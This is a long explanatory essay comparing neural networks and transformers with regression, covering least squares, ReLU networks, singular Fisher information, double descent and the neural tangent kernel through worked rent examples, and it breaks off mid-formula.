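# Neural networks as regression models, and where the comparison fails for transformers

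## Regression, neural networks and four ways to compare them

Regression is a family of statistical methods for estimating how an outcome depends on one or more inputs, such as how rent depends on floor area or how disease risk depends on age and weight. A statistician picks a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and sets them so that the formula's outputs come close to recorded examples. Neural networks, the models used in modern image recognition and chatbots, are made in much the same way. An engineer picks a formula, usually a much larger one, and a computer adjusts its parameters to fit recorded examples. This is also true of transformers, the networks used in nearly all large language models. One can reasonably ask whether all of these networks are simply very large regression models.

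Whether a neural network is a regression model depends on what "regression" means. The word can refer to the goal of training, a particular fitting method, a calculation, or a way of interpreting the results, and a model can match regression in one of these respects but not another. Usage also varies by field. UBC MDS, a data science programme at the University of British Columbia, warns its students that in machine learning "regression" means predicting a continuous quantity and "classification" means predicting a category, while statisticians call both regression. The statisticians' wider usage is the relevant one for language models, because their outputs are categories.

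### Regression

The regression function, E[Y|X], is the average outcome Y among all cases with the same inputs X. If X is a flat's floor area and Y is its rent, the function's value at 60 square metres is the average rent of all flats that size. Nobody observes this average directly, since any data set contains only a few rents scattered around it. An estimator is a rule that turns the data set into a fitted function, which is used as an estimate of the regression function.

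*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) uses six flats near Beihang University as an example. Their areas are 45, 48, 52, 60, 71 and 78 square metres, and their monthly rents are 4,300, 4,500, 3,800, 4,900, 6,500 and 6,600 yuan. The formula is a straight line, rent = w × area + b. Any choice of w and b leaves an error for each flat. The sum of the six squared errors is a loss, a single number that measures how badly the line fits. Least squares is the estimator that picks the w and b with the smallest sum.

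The average flat has 59 square metres and rents for 5,100 yuan. If each flat's deviation from the average area is multiplied by its deviation from the average rent, the products add up to 72,000. The squared deviations in area add up to 872. The best slope is 72,000 / 872, or 82.6, and since the line must pass through the average flat, b is 228.4. Each extra square metre goes with about 83 yuan more rent, and the predicted rent for a flat of 50 square metres is about 4,360 yuan.

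A different estimator gives a different line from the same six flats. Ridge regression adds the squared slope, multiplied by a penalty weight, to the loss, which makes the fit less sensitive to noise. With a penalty weight of 128, the slope becomes 72,000 / (872 + 128) = 72.

Why square the errors? One reason is an assumption about noise. Suppose each rent equals f(x), the formula's output, plus random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of variance σ². The probability density of a rent y is then proportional to exp(−(y − f(x))² / 2σ²). Minus the logarithm of that expression is the squared error times a constant, so the parameters that make the data most probable are exactly the ones that minimize squared error. The other reason needs no Gaussian noise. Over the whole population,

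E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²].

The first term on the right does not depend on f, and the second is zero only when f is the regression function. The function that minimizes expected squared error is therefore the conditional average, whatever the shape of the noise.

Category labels such as ill and healthy cannot be averaged, but if each category is coded as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, the average of those numbers is a probability. The regression function then becomes a list of probabilities, one per category. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the category that occurred. A model that gave it a probability of 0.7 incurs a loss of 0.36, while one that gave it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that squared error and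 cross-entropy come from the same principle applied to two noise models, Gaussian for quantities and categorical for classes. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, minimizes cross-entropy, and so do most neural networks that classify.

### Neural networks

Loe, Murray and Wu (2026), in *Neural Networks as Linear Regression*, introduce networks to statisticians with a network so small that it is a linear regression. Its single node multiplies each input by a number, then adds up the results and a constant. Engineers call the multipliers weights and the constant a bias, where statisticians would say slopes and an intercept. A node may then pass its sum through another function, called an activation function. Several nodes side by side form a layer, and in a deep network the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

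The activation function has to be nonlinear, or the depth achieves nothing: a stack of linear formulas collapses algebraically into one linear formula. A popular choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With one input and two such nodes, the network computes

f(x) = c + a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂ max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The network's graph consists of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a node switches on or off. A statistician could also fit a bent rent line by choosing to put the bend at 60 square metres and adding max(0, area − 60) to the data as an extra column. In the network, training determines where the bends go. A model's features are the quantities it computes from the raw input and then combines, and the main difference from the rent example is that the analyst no longer chooses them.

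That freedom makes a network harder to fit. The straight line had an exact solution, but a network generally has none, so engineers use gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate.

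The method works on the six flats as well. If the line is kept on the average flat, the slope starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.0005, the slope goes to 72, then 81.2, then 82.4, and settles at 82.6. Stopping after one step gives the ridge regression line, with its slope of 72. The estimator therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the loss. For a straight line this hardly matters, because training that runs long enough always ends at the same place. A network's loss can have many low points, as Loe and colleagues note, and the starting values and step sizes affect which of them training reaches. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes a deep learning system by four components: the architecture (the form of the formula), the data, the objective, and the learning rule together with its starting values.

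### Transformers and the stages of their training

Language models predicted the next word before transformers existed. Early ones, known as n-gram models, used only the last few words, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) classes them as mostly statistical regression models. A transformer does the same task using far more of the preceding text.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a fully open family of language models, has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and about 375 billion parameters. It represents each token as a list of 6,144 numbers and passes these lists through 61 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part mixes information between positions. For each token, it scores the relevance of the tokens available to that token,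 converts the scores into weights, and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of "bank", whose meaning depends on whether "river" is nearby. The feed-forward part is an ordinary small network that works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from the 6,144 numbers at the final position. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Taken alone, this step has the form of multinomial logistic regression, the textbook method for outcomes with several categories. It has 6,144 features, 250,624 possible outcomes and about 1.5 billion coefficients. The 61 layers before it produce the features. To generate text, a program picks a token using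 the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

In pretraining, the K2 flagship learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. A shorter middle stage continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens. A model trained only in this way is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training. The K2 Team trained separate copies of the flagship in five domains, including search and tool use, by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful actions more likely. They then merged the copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes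 from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The text supplies the correct answer at every position during pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning the model gets a score for its own output and has no correct answer to compare it with.

### Four questions

People have suspected for decades that machine learning is statistics under new names. The statistician Robert Tibshirani once wrote a joking glossary of matching terms, which Brendan O'Connor (2008) reprinted in *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!* It lists a large grant as $1,000,000 in machine learning and $50,000 in statistics. It also pairs "weights" in machine learning with "parameters" in statistics, and "learning" with "fitting".

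Some writers press the comparison between neural networks and regression. Fokoué's *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) describes a deep network as a "deep, hierarchical GLM". GLMs, or generalized linear models, include linear and logistic regression. Bob Carpenter's *Generalized linear neural network models* (2025) sees "no fundamental difference" between a network and a hand-built combination of inputs, and Zack M. Davis's *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024) calls deep learning curve-fitting. Others emphasize the differences. Boaz Barak's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* (2022) finds training more like teaching a student than fitting a model, and Simon and colleagues stress that networks learn structured internal representations as well as fitting data.

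These writers disagree less than they seem to. Fokoué describes the form of the model and its loss, while Barak describes what training produces, so both can be right. "Is it regression?" combines four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

*Is the training objective a regression objective?* This question is only about the loss, which is a regression objective if it compares the model's output with a target supplied by the data. The rent line meets this definition, and so does next-token pretraining, where the target is the token that came next. Reinforcement learning has no such target, and deciding whether it counts requires more argument. Knowing that a model was trained on a regression objective tells us little about the finished model, since this is equally true of a line with two parameters and a transformer with 375 billion.

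*Would a known regression estimator return the same function from the same data?* It would for a single node, which returns the least-squares line when trained long enough on the six flats. The question is hard to answer for networks with hidden layers. Simon and colleagues describe conditions under which training a network amounts to kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. They also call those conditions unrealistic in some critical ways, mainly because the network's features barely change under them. If a network did match a known estimator, the existing theory of that estimator, including how much data it needs and how large its errors will be, would also apply to the network.

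*Does the network itself carry out a regression when it runs?* Training is over and the weights stay fixed. A transformer's prompt could list the six areas and rents, followed by an area of 50 square metres. If the transformer answers about 4,360 yuan, and does as well on other tables, its layers may be fitting a line as it runs. Doing a new task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. But a good answer has more than one possible explanation. The researchers who tested GPT-3's in-context learning typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. Türkoğlu points out that they left open whether the examples taught the model an unfamiliar task or helped it recognize one from its training.

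*Can a statistician read and test the weights as regression coefficients?* The slope of 82.6 is measured in yuan per square metre. Under the usual assumptions, its standard error is about 17, so the 95% confidence interval from these six flats runs from roughly 36 to 129 yuan. A network's weights have no such direct interpretation or margin of error. Wang and Ji accept that deep learning can count as regression with a network as its formula, but they say that its parameters have no explicit meaning, and they give this as a reason why most classifications exclude networks from regression.

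In the two-node formula above, doubling w₁ and b₁ and halving a₁ leaves every prediction unchanged. Data cannot show which version is correct, so a confidence interval for w₁ alone has no fixed quantity to capture. Carpenter grants that the parameters have no natural interpretation and would instead measure uncertainty in the predictions, by drawing many sets of parameters that are plausible given the data and seeing how far their predictions spread. This approach is sound for a small network. A commenter on his post objected that the standard tools are hard to apply to large ones, because refitting a model hundreds of times is impractical when one fit takes days, and the approximate methods that do scale have often given poorly calibrated uncertainties.

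## A small network fitted to a table of data

Neural networks most resemble regression models when the data form a table, with a row for each example and a column for each input. A network for such data can be small enough to write as a one-line equation, so a statistician can compare it with a standard regression term by term.

### No hidden layer

Statisticians write a generalized linear model as g(E[Y|X]) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. The right-hand side is the linear predictor, and g, the link function, connects it to the average outcome. Loe and colleagues show that the same equation describes a network with a single node. Solved for the average outcome, it becomes

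E[Y|X] = g⁻¹(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ),

so the activation function is the inverse of the link function.

If g⁻¹ leaves its input unchanged and the loss is squared error, the node is a linear regression. For a yes-or-no outcome, an engineer would normally choose the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability, and use cross-entropy as the loss. The node is then identical to a logistic regression, including its parameters. In both cases, the gradient for an example with inputs x, outcome y and prediction ŷ is (ŷ − y)x, up to a constant factor, so each training step changes the weights in proportion to the error.

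Both losses are bowl-shaped, so if the data determine a single best fit, gradient descent reaches the same fit as a statistical package, as it did for the rent line. But if a weighted sum of the inputs perfectly separates the ill patients from the healthy ones, larger weights always lower the cross-entropy, and logistic regression has no finite solution by either method.

At this stage, the practical difference between a regression and a small neural network is what the software reports. A statistical package lists each slope with its standard error and p-value, while neural network software usually returns only predictions. Loe and colleagues say this is why hidden layers are called "hidden".

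### One hidden layer

The activation function max(0, z) is known as a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A network with one hidden ReLU unit, applied to the six flats from the previous section, computes

rent = c + a × max(0, w × area + b).

When w is positive, the line bends where the area equals −b/w. Least squares puts the bend at 52 square metres. The fitted rent is flat at about 4,207 yuan up to that size and then rises by 101 yuan per square metre. The sum of squared errors falls from about 995,000 for the straight line to about 468,000. This is a piecewise-linear regression, but six flats are far too few to show that rents really bend at 52 square metres.

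Gradient descent may miss this solution. If the unit is off for all six flats at the start, a, w and b have no effect on the loss, so only c changes. Training then ends with a prediction of 5,100 yuan for every flat and a sum of squared errors of 6.9 million. If the unit is on for all six, the network is a straight line, and training can settle on the ordinary least-squares line. With a single unit, the starting weights can therefore determine whether the model uses floor area at all. Loe and colleagues report that theorists are generally content with a local minimum because its predictions tend to be good enough, but that experience comes from larger networks.

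The starting weights also cannot all be zero, unlike those in a linear regression. Every hidden unit would then output zero and every hidden weight would have a gradient of zero, so training could change only the constant c. Engineers start from small random numbers instead.

More units allow more bends. With one input, m units give a graph of at most m + 1 straight pieces. With two inputs, such as area and distance from the centre, each unit creates a crease along a line in the plane, and the fitted surface is flat between creases. Statisticians already had similar methods. Segmented regression estimates breakpoints from data, and Jerome Friedman's multivariate adaptive regression splines (1991) add hinge functions one at a time wherever they reduce the error most. A network instead adjusts all its hinges together and can place a crease in any direction.

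Bob Carpenter reaches the same conclusion by starting with a generalized linear model and replacing the linear predictor with a network, leaving the link function and the noise model unchanged. His example has two hidden layers and runs in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics. Everything a statistician does with the outcome (choosing a noise distribution, writing down a likelihood, simulating new data) carries over to the network, but the weights cause problems.

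### Standard errors, p-values and BIC

The previous section showed that doubling one weight and halving another can leave every prediction unchanged. This becomes a problem as soon as a statistician tries to compute a standard error.

Standard errors come from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. For the straight rent line, the slope's Fisher information is 872/σ², where 872 is the sum of squared deviations in area and σ² is the noise variance. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the Fisher information, or about 17 yuan. With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix and the statistician has to invert it.

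Take a very small ReLU network, f(x) = a × max(0, wx), and suppose that w and all the inputs are positive. Then f(x) = awx, and the Fisher information matrix for (a, w) is

(Σx²/σ²) × [ w², aw ; aw, a² ],

with the semicolon separating the two rows. Its determinant is proportional to w²a² − (aw)², which is zero. The matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. The data determine only the product aw. If the product is 6, the pairs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, 0.5) all fit equally well, and no amount of data will narrow the range of possible values for a. The product itself has an ordinary standard error.

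Permutation is a milder problem. Exchanging two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function, so a network with ten hidden units has at least 3,628,800 equivalent sets of weights. These sets are isolated from one another, and a statistician can pick one by listing the units in order of their breakpoints. Fixing the size of every w at 1 also removes the rescaling freedom. Each unit in a one-input network then has two meaningful quantities, the position of its breakpoint and the change in slope there. With enough data, both have standard errors as long as the true change in slope is not zero.

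Suppose an analyst wants a p-value for the claim that the network needs a second unit. Under the null hypothesis, that unit's outgoing weight is zero, so its breakpoint could be anywhere without affecting the predictions. Standard tests assume that every parameter has a definite value under the null hypothesis, so they fail here. The statistician Robert Davies analysed this kind of failure in 1977. False alarms are also more likely because training searches for the bend that reduces the error most. If it could try 20 independent positions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would find at least one apparent bend 64% of the time. Real breakpoints overlap in the data they use, so the false alarm rate is lower than that, but it still exceeds 5%.

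The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to compare models of different sizes, fails for a related reason. Gideon Schwarz's 1978 version subtracts a penalty of (k/2) log n from the log-likelihood, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. The penalty comes from an approximation to a Bayesian average over all parameter values. As n grows, the range of plausible values for each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter adds ½ log n to the penalty. But the range does not shrink along a flat direction, such as the curve aw = 6, so BIC counts two parameters even though the data determine only their product.

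Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory corrects the formula. It replaces k/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient, which is at most k/2 and depends on the shape of the set of best-fitting parameters. Minus the log of the Bayesian average is then approximately

nLₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where Lₙ is the average loss at the best parameters and m is a whole number that also depends on the shape. For the model y = awx plus noise, λ is ½, where BIC assumes 1. With 1,000 data points, BIC's penalty is 6.9 and the correct one is about 3.5. If the true product is zero, the best parameters form two crossing lines, a = 0 and w = 0. Then m is 2, and the penalty drops to about 1.5.

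Singular learning theory therefore gives statisticians a proper way to compare networks of different sizes in principle, but λ is hard to compute for all but simple models. Even with this theory, an individual weight in a network with a hidden layer has no meaning, except in small special cases such as the one-input network with its bends in order.

### Prediction and explanation

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman distinguished two groups of statisticians by their aims. Those in the data modelling culture assume that a particular random process produced the data, then estimate its parameters and interpret them. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown and judge a model by its predictions on new data. Breiman thought that statisticians relied far too heavily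 on data models, and he named neural networks among the alternatives.

He also argued that the coefficients of an ordinary regression are easy to read but less trustworthy than they look. With 30 candidate variables, an analyst can choose five in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting regressions will typically have errors within 1% of the best. The analyst would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. This problem differs from the one with network weights, because these regressions are different functions and an analyst could distinguish them with more data.

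David Cox defended the older culture in a published reply. He argued that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays. Such predictions require some understanding of the mechanism, and held-out examples from the old conditions cannot test them.

Commenters on Carpenter's post divide in much the same way. A health economist who works on clinical models was reluctant to use a model whose workings he could not check for plausibility. Another commenter had stopped reading coefficients even in regressions, if they included interactions between pairs of variables. He plotted predictions instead, and did the same with networks, comparing the predicted probabilities for two people who differed in age or race.

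This second approach works for any model and provides much of what people want from coefficients. Carpenter notes that a coefficient in a generalized linear model is the rate at which the linear predictor changes with one input while the others stay fixed. An analyst can compute the same rate for a network at any chosen input, but it varies with the input, so a single number no longer describes it. The bent rent line, for example, has a rate of 0 at 50 square metres and 101 at 60. As with a regression coefficient, the rate may or may not reflect cause and effect.

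### More weights than data points

Another objection to treating networks as regression concerns their size. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) recounts how classical theory developed around problems with few features and many observations. John D. Cook's *From logistic regression to AI* describes a common rule that resulted, which is to have ten events per parameter. A clinical trial in which 40 of 200 patients have the outcome of interest would therefore allow four parameters. Cook writes that fitting millions sounded insane to people who agonized over the fourth. A network with more weights than data points can usually fit every training point exactly, and textbooks warned that such a fit would predict badly.

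Linear regression can also have many sets of weights that fit the data equally well. The simplest case has one data point. Suppose the inputs are x = (1, 2), the outcome is y = 5, and the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), so least squares has no unique solution.

If the weights start at zero, gradient descent converges to one of the perfect fits, (1, 2). Each step adds a multiple of x to the weights, so they stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, they go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and continue toward (1, 2). This solution's sum of squared weights is 5, the smallest of any perfect fit, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Statisticians call it the minimum-norm solution.

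*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a model that is linear in its weights and any number of data points, gradient descent converges to one particular least-squares solution if the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. The weights remain linear combinations of the training inputs throughout, and only one least-squares solution has that form. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty weight shrinks to zero. So gradient descent on such a model still returns a known regression estimator when there are more parameters than data points.

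The solution depends on the starting weights. If gradient descent started from (2, −1) instead of zero, it would end at (3, 1), because (2, −1) is at right angles to x and each step moves the weights only along x. Both solutions fit the training point, but for a new input of (2, 1), the solution reached from zero predicts 4 and the other predicts 7.

How well does the minimum-norm solution predict? Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived an exact answer for features that are independent, bell-shaped and equally variable, or isotropic. Let n be the number of data points, p the number of features and σ² the noise variance. Leaving aside the noise in the new outcome itself, the expected squared error has two parts. The variance part comes from noise in the training data and equals

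σ² × p/(n − p − 1) when p is at most n − 2, and σ² × n/(p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2.

The bias part is zero below the threshold because the model contains all the relevant features. Above it, the bias part is (1 − n/p) × ‖β‖², where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. The fitted weights must be combinations of the n training inputs, and n random directions in a p-dimensional space capture on average a fraction n/p of ‖β‖², leaving the rest as bias.

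With 100 data points, a noise variance of 1 and ‖β‖² = 5, the formulas give these errors:

| Features | Variance part | Bias part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite | – | infinite |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The test error rises sharply as the number of features approaches the number of data points, then falls as more features are added. At the peak, essentially only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights often have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and the smallest set spreads the prediction over many columns. This second fall in error is the best-known part of the curve called double descent.

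Large models look worse in the total column than in the variance column. At 1,000 features, noise hardly affects the fit, but the fitted weights have shrunk so far that the model does little better than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 5. Hastie and colleagues also show that with isotropic features, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every size.

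Extra features help under other conditions. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider an outcome that depends on 100 features, with 40 data points, ‖β‖² = 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The analyst includes p of the features, chosen at random, and the ones she leaves out act as additional noise. The expected error, now counting the noise in the new outcome, is 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, infinite around 40, 1.57 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is the best. If the analyst knows in advance which features matter most and includes those first, the best model has fewer than 40 features, which agrees with the older textbooks.

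Hastie and colleagues found an even stronger benefit when the features are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables. Each new column supplies more information about those variables, and in their natural examples the error keeps falling as columns are added. Images are probably closer to this case, since thousands of pixels reflect a handful of objects.

### Double descent and benign overfitting in real networks

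The double descent curve predates modern deep learning. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues on the theory of simple learning systems, and to Robert Duin's experiments with minimum-norm linear classifiers on real data. Wilson dates its first appearance to 1989 or earlier. It became famous thirty years later, when Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named it and showed it in random-feature regression, random forests and small neural networks.

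Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, then looked for double descent in the kinds of networks in use at the time. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random labels on 15% of the training images. As width increased, error on new images fell, rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit the training labels, and fell again. Error followed the same pattern during the training of a large enough network of fixed size. They also found the peak in transformers trained to translate. Because more data moves the peak towards larger models, some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Label noise made all these effects stronger, although a few settings showed a peak without it.

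In a 2016 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that image networks that predicted well on real labels could also fit completely random labels without error. This raised the question of why networks that could memorize their training data still generalized. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021) points out that the phrase sounds contradictory only because people had come to use "overfitting" for both the close fit and the bad predictions expected to follow. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), the overfitting in many real cases falls between benign and harmful, though closer to benign.

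Wilson argues that neither phenomenon is unique to neural networks. For example, he fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The polynomial relies on its low-degree terms and predicts sensibly when the data come from a simple curve, but it also passes through every point when the data are pure noise. He also reproduces the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian regression method. In his view, benign overfitting requires only a flexible model that favors simple solutions among those that fit the data.

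One family of theoretical results bounds a model's error on new data by its training error plus a term that depends on the trained model's compressed size in bits. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Wilson cites a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10.

Wilson uses the flat directions that made the Fisher information singular to explain why a larger network can end up simpler. As a network grows, the solutions that fit the data and tolerate changes in the weights take up a growing share of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to land on one. He measures this with effective dimensionality, Σλᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and α is a constant. A sharply curved direction counts as nearly one parameter and a flat direction as nearly zero.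 Flat directions may therefore help the predictions, even though they ruin the standard errors for individual weights.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, doubt that this measure explains double descent in linear regression, because in their analysis it does not fall once p exceeds n. They show that a minimum-norm regression on more than n features gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n new features, each a combination of the original ones. In their explanation, adding columns past the threshold improves those n combinations without adding coefficients to fit.

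"A U-turn on Double Descent" measures a model's size using the weights it puts on the training outcomes, since a regression prediction is a weighted sum of those outcomes. The measure is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training points. A method that averages the 10 nearest neighbours out of 100 data points therefore has 10 effective parameters. When test error is plotted against this measure, the double descent curves for linear regression, trees and boosting become the textbook U-shape.

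For the isotropic example in the table, the measure is 100 times the variance column, which gives 102 effective parameters for the model with 50 features, 1,000 for the one with 90 and 11 for the one with 1,000. One weakness of the measure is that it contains part of the error it is meant to explain. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that double descent could never appear with such a measure. Their own measure depends on how much a model's feature vectors differ between inputs. With it, double descent still appears for random-feature regression and random forests, but not for neural networks, because the larger networks are less complex by their measure.

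Allerbo and Schön also found a flaw in the 2019 demonstration of double descent on handwritten digits. Each small network had started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, while the large networks had started from random weights. The second descent began exactly at the size where the procedure changed. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random starts throughout, double descent still appeared as the number of hidden units grew, so the effect is real.

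Double descent may not matter much in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and that ordinary regularization, such as stopping training early, is expected to remove it. Language models are often not past the threshold anyway. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and has about 375 billion parameters, or about 40 tokens per parameter, and Cook gives a rough figure of 100 tokens per parameter for large language models. That is more data per parameter than his rule for clinical trials requires, although neighbouring tokens are much less independent than patients.

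A network with more weights than data points can still be a regression model. Linear regression behaves in the same surprising ways when it has more coefficients than data points, and statisticians can calculate why.

### When linear regression is a good model of a network

Dmitry Vaintrob's *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model of generalization* suggests why a linear model would predict some of the behaviour of a nonlinear one. He calls his explanation a hot take and is not confident that it is right, but he is more confident in the four assumptions behind it.

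He assumes that a network's computation splits into many features, each occupying a few dimensions, and that later steps process these features separately or in small groups. He also assumes that the data vary fairly smoothly within each feature's space, and that the correct output is close to linear over short distances. Finally, he assumes that a typical change to the weights affects only a small cluster of similar examples, such as the texts in which "Obama" follows "Barack". If all of this holds, each change amounts to fitting a linear function to a few nearby points in a few dimensions, and training would consist largely of many small linear regressions at different levels of detail.

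The assumption about local changes looks the weakest for small networks. Vaintrob supports it with functions that take the largest value among several linear functions, so shifting one changes the result only where it is the largest. A one-layer ReLU network instead adds up the outputs of its hidden units. In the rent example, changing the outgoing weight a alters the prediction for every flat above 52 square metres. Changing predictions in only one region would require adjusting several units together. Vaintrob himself expects networks to learn in a more diffuse way too, for example when they pick up general rules of logic.

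Local linearity in the raw inputs fails for some tasks, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so no linear function of the digits helps predict it. A network can solve the task only by first computing features in which the answer is simpler, and a model made of small regressions does not explain where those features come from.

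The most important assumption is that the features are low-dimensional. Vaintrob says the other assumptions are meaningless without it, because random points in a high-dimensional space are all far apart, so no example has close neighbours. He reports that nearly all engineers believe some version of this assumption. A commenter adds that linear regression cannot describe data with a hierarchical structure, such as a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters.

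Hastie and colleagues qualify their own results in a similar way. Their regressions use features fixed in advance, while a network generally learns its features and its regression at the same time. The regressions correspond directly to networks only in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change during training.

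## Training as kernel regression when the weights barely move

A trained network sometimes computes the same function as a known regression estimator. If its weights barely move during training, the network behaves like a linear model, and a formula can give its final predictions without training it. The formula is a kernel regression, which bases each prediction on the input's similarity to the training examples. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler derived this result in 2018.

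### A network as a linear model in its weights

Let θ₀ stand for the starting weights. After a small change in the weights, the prediction for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one number per weight, the rate at which the prediction for x changes with that weight. These numbers stay the same throughout training, so they serve as the features of a linear regression whose coefficients are the changes in the weights. The model is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x.

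The rent network from the previous section, rent = c + a × max(0, w × area + b), has one feature for each of its four weights. Suppose it starts at c = 0, a = 1, w = 1 and b = −52. A flat of 60 square metres has the features (1, 8, 60, 1), in the order c, a, w, b. A flat of 71 square metres has (1, 19, 71, 1). At 50 square metres the hidden unit is off, so the features are (1, 0, 0, 0).

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients:

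K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

The NTK is 1 + 152 + 4,260 + 1 = 4,414 for the flats of 60 and 71 square metres, and 1 for those of 60 and 50. A training step that corrects the predicted rent of the 60-square-metre flat will therefore also move the prediction for the 71-square-metre flat a long way, but will hardly change the prediction for the 50-square-metre flat. In this sense, the NTK measures how similar two inputs are under the network's initial weights.

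### From gradient descent to a closed formula

Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the steps are very small. Each step moves the weights along the gradients of the training examples, in proportion to their errors. By the chain rule, the prediction for any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is exact for any network at any moment, provided that K is computed from the current weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses it to track the predictions on the training set instead of the weights. A network may have billions of weights, but it makes only one prediction per training example, and the loss is a bowl-shaped function of those predictions.

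If K, the table of kernel values for every pair of training examples, stays fixed, the equation has an exact solution. The list of training errors at time t is r(t) = exp(−Kt) r(0), so the errors shrink exponentially, at speeds set by the eigenvalues of K. For example, if two training examples have outcomes 3 and 0, and the kernel value is 2 for each with itself and 1 between them, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. If the network starts by predicting 0 for everything, the part of the error that the two examples share shrinks as e⁻³ᵗ, and the part in which they differ shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. At t = 1, 5% of the shared part and 37% of the difference remain.

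As in the linear regressions of the previous section, the total change in the weights is a combination of the training examples' features, Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀). The prediction for a new input is then f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where f₀ is the untrained network. Only one choice of α makes the errors on the training set zero, as long as K has an inverse, and it gives

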